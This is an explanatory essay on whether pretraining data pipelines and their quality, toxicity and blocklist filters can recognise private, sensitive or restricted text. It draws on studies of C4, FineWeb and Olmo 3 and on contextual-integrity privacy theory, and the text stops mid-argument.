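# Can pretraining pipelines recognise personal, sensitive and restricted text?

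## What is a normative category, and how does a pipeline sort text?

In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a large language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Developers take most of this text from the web. Raw web text contains a lot of spam, menus and repetition, so before training they run it through a pipeline, a chain of programs that clean the pages, discard most of them and label the rest. Developers mainly want these programs to find high-quality text, meaning text that resembles some chosen standard of good or useful writing.

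A page can meet that standard even if the developers should not use it, as with a leaked hospital letter. A normative category is a class of text defined by a rule about who may use it and for what, regardless of its topic or how well it is written. Whether a pipeline could recognise such a class depends on what information its programs use, which is easiest to see by following one page through the pipeline.

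### One page, from crawl to training mix

Suppose the page is a village forum thread where people are arguing about parking, and one of them names a man at number 14 and mentions that he has hepatitis.

First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, finds the thread. Most open pipelines start from copies saved by Common Crawl, an organisation that has published snapshots of the web since 2007. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), a single snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, fetched in two weeks. Developers combine many snapshots. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that began with 104 snapshots and 252.6 billion documents, and gives a count at nearly every later stage.

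The next step is text extraction. The saved copy is computer code that contains the villagers' words, and a program has to pull them out. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained small models on the same pages extracted in two ways, and the cleaner extraction gave the better model. But extraction also removes most of what surrounded the text, so the later programs have little to work with beyond the words and the web address. *CORTEX* (2026) compares five pipelines, and only its own also keeps metadata such as the date of publication.

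A language classifier then estimates how likely the page is to be English. Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 0.65, while the more recent *CuraWeb* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. Around this point, developers also apply heuristic rules, which are simple hand-written tests. The *Olmo 3* team dropped addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Together with the language check, these rules cut the collection to 38.8 billion documents. One of Penedo and colleagues' rules removes any page on which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. A chatty forum thread could easily fail that test, whether or not it mentions hepatitis.

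Removing duplicates takes out most of what remains. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences, runs them through 112 functions that turn text into numbers, and keeps the smallest number from each function. It then sorts the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight, and two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in any one group. For pages whose sequences overlap by a fraction *s*, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or 56% at an overlap of 0.7 and 98.8% at 0.85. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion documents.

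The remaining steps are the first to involve anything resembling judgement. The Olmo team gave each page one of 24 topics and a quality score, then divided every topic into 20 tiers by score, which made 480 bins. The scores came from a classifier trained with instruction data, chat logs and plain-language explanations as good examples and 30 gigabytes of ordinary web pages as bad ones. For the last stage, mixing, the team trained many very small models on different blends of topics, used the results to predict which blend would work best, and drew pages from the bins accordingly. Good pages can be included more than once. In one example from the report, the bottom 40% of a topic is discarded and the top 5% appears seven times in the training mix. About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final mix, roughly one in eighty of those at the start.

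### Scores, thresholds and the price of reading

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or a number to a text. Developers train it on examples that people or a larger model have labelled. fastText, which takes the least compute of the classifiers in common use, learns a weight for each word and short phrase and combines them. In a method that takes more compute, developers first convert each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and then train a small model on the embeddings.

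The educational classifier of Penedo and colleagues is of the second kind, and many later pipelines have borrowed it. They had a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small model to reproduce those grades and ran it over 15 trillion tokens, the words and word pieces that models read. They set a threshold, keeping pages with a rounded score of 3 or more and removing the rest, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. The grading criteria cover relevance to school curricula, coherence and suitability for children, but not privacy or permission.

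A developer can also set a threshold to remove a fixed share of documents. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open Swiss models, describes a filter that removes the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores. Such a filter removes 5% whether the truly toxic share is 1% or 20%.

Labelling a whole corpus with a large model is slow. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, has the clearest figures. A 32-billion-parameter model labelled 1.4 pages a second on each chip, while a half-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it labelled about 70. The small model labelled 23.6 billion pages in about a week on 512 chips, which would have taken the large one more than a year. On average, the small model was nearly as accurate. Mean agreement with two stronger models on a random sample fell only from 0.74 to 0.71,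 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But an average can hide a failure on the one label somebody needs. For errors in text extraction, one of the twelve labels, agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.27.

Other work uses classifiers that need even less compute. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) trained a 140-million-parameter classifier on topic labels from a 405-billion-parameter model, and the *Olmo 3* team then distilled that classifier into fastText. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) also uses a fastText copy of the educational classifier, which it describes as comparable in accuracy. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) uses a 73-million-parameter classifier on stored embeddings and reports a loss of 7.5% in accuracy overall, but 17.4% on fine-grained document type, which depends on the whole page. The embeddings cover only 512 tokens, so they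 would probably miss a remark about a neighbour in the thirtieth reply of a thread.

### Counting the mistakes

Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake, and people measure them in several ways that are easy to confuse. For example, a hypothetical classifier might look for medical records in a sample of 1,000 pages.

| | Medical record | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
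| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the whole collection that belongs to the category, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of the category that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged pages that belong to the category, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The false-positive rate is the share of pages outside the category that the classifier flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Those 45 pages are more than a third of all flagged pages, and that share is much higher when the category is rare. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 71% here. It gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit a developer trying to keep medical records out of a model.

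Language is easy to classify because the words themselves identify it. *CORTEX* cites a recall of 1.000 for English and 0.984 for Chinese for the fastText language classifier on a standard test. Mathematics is harder. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, a basic fastText classifier with a threshold of 0.5 found 74.6% of the pages from a hand-checked list of maths sites while selecting 3.8% of the crawl. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised recall to 98.5%, but the classifier then selected 47.9% of the crawl. The aim there was to collect maths pages, but anyone using the same classifier to remove them would have to discard nearly half the crawl to catch almost all of them. Sorting with the labels of the 32-billion-parameter model instead gave 98.0% recall while selecting only 0.5% of the crawl, so the trade-off depends heavily on how good the classifier is.

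All of these measures also require correct labels to compare against. Penedo and colleagues report an F1 of 82% for their educational classifier, using the large model's grades as the correct labels. The figure therefore measures how well the classifier reproduces those grades, and would not reveal systematic errors in how the large model graded educational value.

### What makes a category normative

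The *Olmo 3* report describes a normative rule for filtering academic PDFs. The team wanted to remove those that exposed people's private details, so it used the test "is this document type intended for public dissemination?" Looking for names and employers had not worked, because a conference paper and a bank statement can contain the same ones. A 12-billion-parameter model read the first page of each PDF for sensitive details, a 4-billion-parameter model classified the document type from the first 5,000 characters, and a set of rules combined the two results. This removed 4.9% of 156 million PDFs. The team did not run the filter on the web pages it had also collected, which were about sixty times as numerous.

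Normative categories come in three kinds here. The simplest is personal identifiers, strings that point to a particular person, such as a name, an email address or a passport number. Some have a fixed format, which developers search for. Hernández-Cano and colleagues replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with neutral markers. The Turkish pipeline in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) masks personal data in the same pass as the quality classifier, but as a separate step.

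A sensitive personal fact is a fact about an identifiable person that law or custom protects more strictly than other facts. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, lists racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Criminal convictions are not on the list, though other rules protect them. Even a mention of a minor injury can count as health data. A press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on a 2003 case says that Mrs Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer, put up web pages about herself and 18 colleagues, and mentioned that one colleague had hurt her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds. The headnote of the judgment, on the legal database Lexploria, classes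 that remark as personal data concerning health.

The remaining kind is restricted text, whose source or terms limit its use, such as confidential documents, licensed works, pages whose owners have opted out, and material that a community keeps to itself. The evidence that a text is restricted is often outside the text itself. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked which websites disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025 and deleted everything from those sites, including pages crawled years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English tokens without any program having to analyse the text.

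Hazardous knowledge, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen, is a related category because developers also remove it on normative grounds. But it is defined by the harm a reader could do with it, so a freely licensed textbook that names nobody may contain plenty of it.

A text's topic is different from its normative category. The 24 topics of Wettig and colleagues include Health, which covers medicine, and Food & Dining, which covers recipes. The twelve labels in *Essential-Web v1.0* describe a page's subject, type, difficulty, quality and extraction errors, but none indicates whether anyone may use the page.

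### Four texts on the same scales

Four invented snippets show how these scales relate.

- A leaked medical letter: "Thank you for referring Mrs Ingrid Solberg, whose biopsy confirmed an early-stage lymphoma. She has tolerated the first cycle of treatment well."
- A recipe, on a page that invites anyone to copy it: "grans flapjaks!! melt buter n syrup, chuck in oats, 180 for 20 min DONT burn it"
- An encyclopedia article under an open licence: "HIV infects cells of the immune system. With effective treatment, people with the virus can expect to live long lives."
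- The forum post, on a site that admits crawlers: "fyi tom reyes at no 14 has hepatitis, thats why hes never at work"

| Text | Writing | Topic | Personal identifier | Sensitive personal fact | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical letter | Good | Health | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recipe | Poor | Food & Dining | No | No | No |
| HIV article | Good | Health | No | No | No |
| Forum post | Poor | Health | Yes | Yes | No |

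None of the four texts is hazardous. Suppose a developer wants to remove the letter and the post using only the usual tools. A filter that keeps only good writing removes the recipe and the post, so its precision and recall are both 50%. Deleting everything about health removes both targets but also the HIV article, for a precision of 67%, and on the real web it would remove most of what a model could learn about medicine. The four texts are hand-picked, and in a real crawl bad writing and private gossip may well occur together more often than they do here. "Quality" can also mean different things. An educational classifier might give the letter a low score because it teaches nothing, and so remove it by luck.

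A text can also belong to some of the three normative categories and not others. The letter is personal, sensitive and restricted, but the post is only personal and sensitive. The post is a problem because it puts a man's name next to the name of a disease. A filter for opted-out sites would not remove it, since its site allows crawling, and a pattern rule would miss it because it contains no email address, IP address or bank account number.

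## Do quality filters and word blocklists already remove such text?

Quality filters might remove a lot of private or harmful text, even though developers did not design them to find it, if such text tends to appear on the same badly written pages as spam. Many pipelines also use a word blocklist to catch offensive pages. Several research groups have tested what these filters keep and remove from web text. Nearly all of that work is about toxic text, meaning hateful, obscene or dangerous text, and very little is about private text.

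### What a quality classifier learns

OpenAI built a quality classifier for GPT-3 in 2020. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. For good examples they took 240 million words in equal parts from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and OpenWebText, a set of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. For bad examples they took 240 million words at random from Common Crawl. Nobody labelled any page as harmful, private or confidential. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that weights words and short phrases much as fastText does, to tell the two sets apart. It correctly classified 91.7% of the text held out from training.

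Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what such a classifier measures when it is as accurate as possible. The score of a page *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *p*_good(*x*) ÷ (*p*_good(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*)),

where *p*_good(*x*) is the probability of finding the page among the good examples and *p*_web(*x*) the probability of finding it in the crawl. So harm or privacy affects the score only if it is more common in one set than in the other. Suppose that one page in 100 mentions a named person's illness, among the good examples and in the crawl alike. Knowing only that about a page leaves its score at 0.5. If such pages are three times as common among the good examples, perhaps because Wikipedia has so many biographies, the score rises to 0.75.

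The good examples contain a lot of text about real people. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the websites in OpenWebText supply 75% of its documents, and that nearly all of the ten largest are news outlets. News stories name people and report their illnesses, trials and divorces, so a leaked document that reads like a news story would probably score well.

Nait Saada and colleagues also tested the common belief that these classifiers pick out pages resembling the good examples. They trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-scoring slices of a crawl. The models generally got better at answering science questions, but with all but one of the sets of good examples, the narrowest slices made them worse at predicting the good examples. This is because the formula scores a page partly on how unlike the rest of the crawl it is, so the classifier mostly removes text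 typical of the raw web. That removes menus and spam, but a fluent page of abuse could easily stay.

### Seven filters on the same crawl

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested how much harmful text stays. They began with a survey of 55 technical reports on English language models, which they found mainly through six public leaderboards. They sorted the methods for keeping harmful text out into eight groups:

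- using only trusted sources such as Wikipedia
- following links that people had upvoted
- quality classifiers
- toxicity classifiers
- word lists and similar rules
- blocklists of web addresses
- human reviewers or communities who help to choose or label the data
- an internal safety policy that the developer applies without giving details

Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of any filtering method for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Most developers had not released the scripts needed to repeat the filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier also saw developers shift work over time from filtering pretraining data to correcting the model afterwards.

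They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. They searched the pages for people's names and matched these to a database of 10.8 million people with known gender and origin, most of it from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion structured database. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. They then ran seven filters on the text containing those mentions: two word lists, three toxicity classifiers, and two quality classifiers in the style of GPT-3's, one trained to recognise Wikipedia and the other OpenWebText.

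Stranisci and Hardmeier counted a sentence as harmful if a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged it, and checked how many of these sentences the quality filters kept. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and a larger share of the harmful ones. The paper gives that share as 90.5% in a table and 93.5% in the text, and the 2025 preprint has the same discrepancy, so the right value is unclear. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones. Randomly deleting as many sentences as each filter did would have removed more of the harmful ones, 15% rather than at most 9.5% for the Wikipedia filter and 45% rather than 30.7% for the OpenWebText filter.

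This result has two limitations. First, the sample contains only sentences about people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry. Much of the nasty writing about celebrities and politicians is in news stories and commentary, which resemble the good examples, and a filter may remove gossip about an unknown neighbour at a different rate. Second, the harmful label is rough because no person checked it. One of the five most frequent matches for Hatebase, a list of hate-speech terms, was the phrase "married to", so some of the surviving sentences were harmless. Even so, these numbers give no evidence that a quality filter removes harmful text faster than other text.

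The toxicity classifiers often flagged different sentences. Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a fastText classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8%, or about 950, of those that fastText flagged. Of all the sentences flagged by profanity-check or fastText, roughly a quarter were flagged by both. Part of the gap may come from the thresholds, because Stranisci and Hardmeier set Perspective and profanity-check to flag only sentences with a toxicity probability of at least 0.8, and a lower setting would have flagged more. Still, a developer who swaps one toxicity classifier for another can remove largely different sentences.

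The filters also differed in whose mentions they removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Share of mentions removed | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 4.2% | 3% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
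| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.52% | 0.21% | 0.22% |
| Wikipedia quality filter | 12.7% | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| OpenWebText quality filter | 33.1% | 33.4% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

With every word list and toxicity classifier, a group of women lost the largest share, though for Perspective the difference is too small to mean much. The quality filters removed men more often. Among Western women, the occupation that the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed most often was pornographic actor, which is not among the group's most common occupations in the full sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad, but it further reduces mentions of women, who already had far fewer than men.

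### The word list behind C4

Google researchers used the word list in the top row of the table to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from a Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. They removed every page that contained even one listed word. The list was originally meant to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. It has 403 English terms, according to Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*.

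In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist to see what it had removed. The corpus had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens without the list, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it, so the list removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, as one would expect, since a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

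Dodge and colleagues then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters of similar text. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, health, law or politics. Among the four invented snippets, the blocklist would remove the HIV article from C4 if it contained the listed word "sex". The leaked medical letter and the post about Tom Reyes contain no listed word, so they would stay.

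Dodge and colleagues checked which groups the list affected by searching for 22 kinds of identity term, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be missing from the filtered corpus. In a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the team judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, so the list removed some of what it was meant to, but it also removed a considerable number of harmless pages.

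The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled, using a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining pages. A model that learned dialects from tweets may well mislabel long web pages, especially in such small classes, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by mislabelling alone. Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on the filtered pages to do badly on text from and about these groups, and advised against using blocklists to filter web corpora.

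Some developers kept using word blocklists. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a corpus of mostly permissively licensed text, reports using keyword lists against obscene and adult pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes dropping entire websites where listed expressions exceeded a small threshold. Its developers chose high recall over precision and acknowledge that their list blocks many harmless sites.

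Quality filters and word blocklists were not aimed at personal identifiers or restricted text. Dodge and colleagues thought it likely that C4 still contained personally identifiable information and copyrighted text, and left it to others to measure how much.

### Harmful text and text about harm

A word blocklist removes a page about preventing suicide along with a page that encourages it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tried to separate the two with three labels. A page is Toxic if it promotes or enables harm, Topical if it discusses a harmful subject neutrally or critically, and Safe if it does neither. Each page gets a label for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual harm, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For example, under illegal activities, an IBM article on ethical hacking is Topical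 and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is Toxic.

Mendu and colleagues wrote a long prompt, TTP, that has OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni apply the labels. To test it, two experts labelled 491 web pages by hand. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of 1. For use on whole crawls, Mendu's team trained a much smaller model, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 pages that TTP had labelled. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters and reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page.

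| Toxic pages | TTP precision | TTP recall | HarmFormer precision | HarmFormer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any harm | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the same hand-labelled pages, Perspective had a precision of 0.80 but a recall of only 0.51. The columns for TTP and HarmFormer are not directly comparable, because Mendu and colleagues compared TTP with the experts' labels but HarmFormer only with TTP's. On a separate public test of short texts, which used the same labels for both, TTP had an F1 of 0.80 and HarmFormer 0.73. At most about a third of the 491 pages were Toxic, which is many times the share in a real crawl. Precision on a real crawl would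 therefore probably be lower, although many of the harmless pages would also be easier to recognise.

Both classifiers did well on sexual content and badly on hate. Mendu and colleagues trace many of the errors to "reporting" pages, which repeat somebody's hateful statement or describe an attack without endorsing it. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages like these. They use nearly the same words as hateful pages, so the label depends on whether the writer is endorsing hate or reporting it. A court opinion that quotes a threat would be hard to classify for the same reason.

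Mendu and colleagues also ran TTP on a million pages each from raw Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, the corpus that Penedo and colleagues made. This is close to a direct test of whether ordinary cleaning removes harmful text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how FineWeb's pipeline drops adult sites with a URL blocklist and applies many of C4's text-quality rules. TTP labelled 4.1% of pages Toxic in raw Common Crawl, 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb. C4's lower rate comes mainly from sexual content, which fell from 2.2% to 0.5%. Hate and violence rose slightly in C4, from 0.2% to 0.3%, and ideological harm rose from 0.2% to 0.5%. In FineWeb, self-inflicted harm rose from 0.9% to 1.6%.

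These percentages are shares of the pages left after filtering, so a category's share can grow simply because the filters removed shopping pages. They also include TTP's errors. But someone training on FineWeb would still get almost as high a proportion of toxic pages as someone training on the raw crawl. Topical pages became much more common, rising from 3.4% in the raw crawl to 6.8% in C4 and 10.6% in FineWeb, probably because the filters leave relatively more news, health and law.

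The amount of harmful text to remove depends heavily on how harm is defined. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites an earlier estimate by Luccioni and Viviano that 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages contain hate speech. That is at least ten times the 0.2% that TTP labelled Toxic for hate and violence.

Mendu and colleagues' labels are closer to a normative category than quality is, because they depend on what a text does as well as on its subject. They still do not cover privacy. Their illegal activities category includes methods for doxing (publishing someone's private details to harm them), but a page that only contains private details may not fall under any of the five harms. The letter about Mrs Solberg's lymphoma would therefore most likely be labelled Safe.

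### Quality as a value judgement

Gururangan and colleagues object to treating quality and normative categories as separate, because deciding what counts as good text also determines whose writing the model learns from. They tested this argument on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Their copy of the GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with an average score one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. All the factors together explained about 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

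The scores also corresponded poorly to other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than both prize-winning non-fiction and fan fiction.

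Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted what the owners wrote about themselves, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site. The quality classifiers acted largely as topic filters. When the team used a copy of the GPT-3 classifier to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, they lost 33% of home inspectors' pages. When they kept only the top 10%, they retained 38% of news correspondents' pages. Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia, and one language filter removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe.

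The filters generally kept individuals' pages more often than organisations', although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. One widely used set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. In the school newspapers, by contrast, opinion pieces written in the first or second person scored five percentage points lower than others. So quality filters show no consistent tendency to remove or keep personal writing.

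Newer filters also favour certain kinds of text. Wettig and colleagues trained a model on the same mix of topics and formats that the educational classifier of Penedo and colleagues tends to select, without using its scores, and got up to 84% of the benefit of the full filter. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) calls text quality "inherently ambiguous" and uses separate classifiers for educational value, science content and toxicity. Some of the bias may be avoidable. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that applying an educational classifier to other languages introduced no cultural bias in its tests, although a version trained only on English did worse on one cultural benchmark with larger models.

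The objection does show that a quality filter is never neutral, and that developers should say which standard they chose and why. But a judgement about what a model should learn from is different from a rule about who may use a text. Lucy and colleagues note that some authors would prefer to be left out of training data because of consent or copyright concerns. Such preferences have no effect on a quality score, so a filter may keep the page of a news correspondent who wants to be left out, or remove the page of a home inspector who wants to be included. Developers who care about both questions use separate steps. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues describe how the makers of Apertus started largely from web data already selected for quality, but still needed separate steps for opted-out sites, identifiers and toxicity.

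The two kinds of category also change for different reasons. Correcting the spelling in the forum post would probably raise its quality score, but the post would still reveal Tom Reyes's hepatitis to his neighbours. If Mrs Solberg published her medical letter herself, the main reason for keeping it out of a training set might disappear, but its quality score would stay the same because its words would not have changed.

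## Can the words alone show whether a text may be used?

A program that reads only the words cannot distinguish a leaked copy of Mrs Solberg's letter from one she published herself. A theory of privacy called contextual integrity describes fairly exactly what information the program lacks, and a short mathematical argument uses that description to derive a limit on how accurate any text-only classifier can be. This limit matters less when the setting can often be inferred from the text.

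### Five facts about a flow of information

The theory comes from Helen Nissenbaum, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Its central claim is that people have privacy when information about them flows in keeping with the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes every such flow with five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on
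- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the transmission principle, which is the condition on which it passes, such as "in confidence", "with the subject's consent" or "because the law requires it"

Senders, recipients and subjects are people acting in a role, such as physician, priest or employer. When a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence, that flow of information fits the norms of medicine. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the subject and the type of information are the same, but the flow breaks those norms.

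Privacy in this sense does not require secrecy. Tax authorities require people to reveal their earnings, and Nissenbaum counts that as an appropriate flow with no loss of privacy. The subject's wishes don't always decide whether a flow is appropriate, either. She argues that the purposes of health care can justify telling public health officials about a contagious disease even if the patient would prefer otherwise.

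*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) describes a test that changes one parameter at a time. In one item, a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition and has Jordan's permission to share this. The person who asks about it is a consulting specialist, a family member, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. The coworker could answer all five with the same sentence, but a reader may well feel differently about the five cases.

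Nissenbaum holds that a description of a flow is ambiguous unless it gives all five parameters. She cites two large survey experiments in support, which indicated that different people fill in the gaps in different ways. A scraped page nearly always has gaps. For the forum post about Tom Reyes's hepatitis, they look like this:

| Parameter | In the village | In the training corpus |
|---|---|---|
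| Subject | Tom Reyes, a neighbour | His name and house number |
| Type of information | An illness | An illness |
| Sender | Somebody who knows him, or knows of him | At most a username |
| Recipient | People who read the village forum | The developer, and perhaps anyone who uses the model |
| Transmission principle | Perhaps gossip, perhaps a broken confidence | No trace |

Scraped text usually still shows the type of information, and often the subject. It also shows the sender if the page has a byline and the extraction program keeps it. Scraping changes the recipient, and people seldom write down the transmission principle, except in notices such as "confidential" at the top of a letter. The web address may hint at the sender and the intended readers, and licences, opt-outs and other source records can fill in some of the rest.

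The list of five may also be too short. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who has worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, has urged her to add a parameter for how the recipient uses the information, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. This parameter would matter here because training a model on a thread about parking is a very different use from reading it.

### Accessible to the public, or meant for it?

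Brown, Lee and colleagues applied the theory to training data in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). In their view, a model that preserves privacy must reveal private information only in the right contexts and to the right people. They argue that developers cannot ensure this by finding and deleting private passages, because secrets in ordinary language have no clear boundaries.

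In one example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, Bob asks about custody of her children, and he later tells Charlie about the divorce. Deleting everything Alice wrote leaves two messages from Bob that reveal her secret, even though his question about custody never mentions divorce. Counting how many people know something doesn't show whether it is still secret either. More than 300 journalists exchanged messages about the Panama Papers, a leak of documents on shell companies, for over a year before they published anything.

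The same problem affects text that anybody can read. Brown and colleagues write that "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". Some of this text comes from leaked emails, or from people who post someone's details to harm that person. Some is on social media pages that their owners accidentally made public. Other text was meant to be public, but for a narrow purpose. A programmer put a name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub as contact details, and researchers later extracted them from a language model. People also delete or correct pages, but a model trained on the earlier version may still reproduce it. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text that its authors explicitly intended for the public.

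Many people would reply that anyone who posts on an open website has given up any claim to control who reads the post. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, calls the general form of this reply the "knock-down" argument, because courts, companies and philosophers have found it so convincing. According to the argument, a man who walks through town in a red sweater cannot expect others to look away, forget what they saw or keep quiet about it, and forcing them to would restrict their freedom. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), the US Supreme Court used similar reasoning to allow police to search rubbish that a man had put out for collection. Applied to pretraining, the argument is that a crawler does only what any visitor to the site may do, but faster.

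Nissenbaum answers partly that the argument dates from a time when being seen had few consequences. She imagines a man going about his business one day. One person notices his blue polo shirt, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son's progress with a teacher, and a fourth sees him at a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each of them learns little about him, but anyone with a database that permanently combined these public observations could learn a great deal. Similarly, when court records were on paper, anyone who wanted one had to travel to the courthouse and copy it, and that effort protected people even without a rule.

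In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum restates the answer using the five parameters. Putting court records online doesn't change the subject or the type of information, but it changes who receives the records and on what conditions. Anyone who says "public is public" is therefore treating two flows as the same after comparing only some of their features. The argument also needs a precise meaning for "public", but Hartzog (2019) points out in *The Public Information Fallacy* that the word has no set definition in law or policy.

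This answer shows that being accessible does not settle whether a text may be used, but it leaves open whether training on accessible text is wrong. Nissenbaum's theory favours existing norms by default, but a new practice can be justified if it better serves the people affected, wider political values and the purposes of the setting. A developer might argue that if a model learns spelling and grammar from the village forum and never repeats anything about Tom Reyes, it sends no information about him to anybody.

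Brown and colleagues' rule would avoid the dispute, but it requires working out which texts their authors intended for the public, and they admit that this remains difficult. The *Olmo 3* team attempts this for PDFs by testing whether a type of document is intended for public dissemination. But the type is a rough guide, since a letter may have been published by its owner or leaked.

### Why a better classifier would not be enough

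We can state the difficulty as an argument with three premises. Let *x* be the words of a text and *c* its circumstances, meaning who passed it on, to whom and on what terms. Let *Y* be 1 if the text is off limits for training and 0 otherwise.

1. Whether a text is off limits depends on both *x* and *c*.
2. The classifier receives only *x*.
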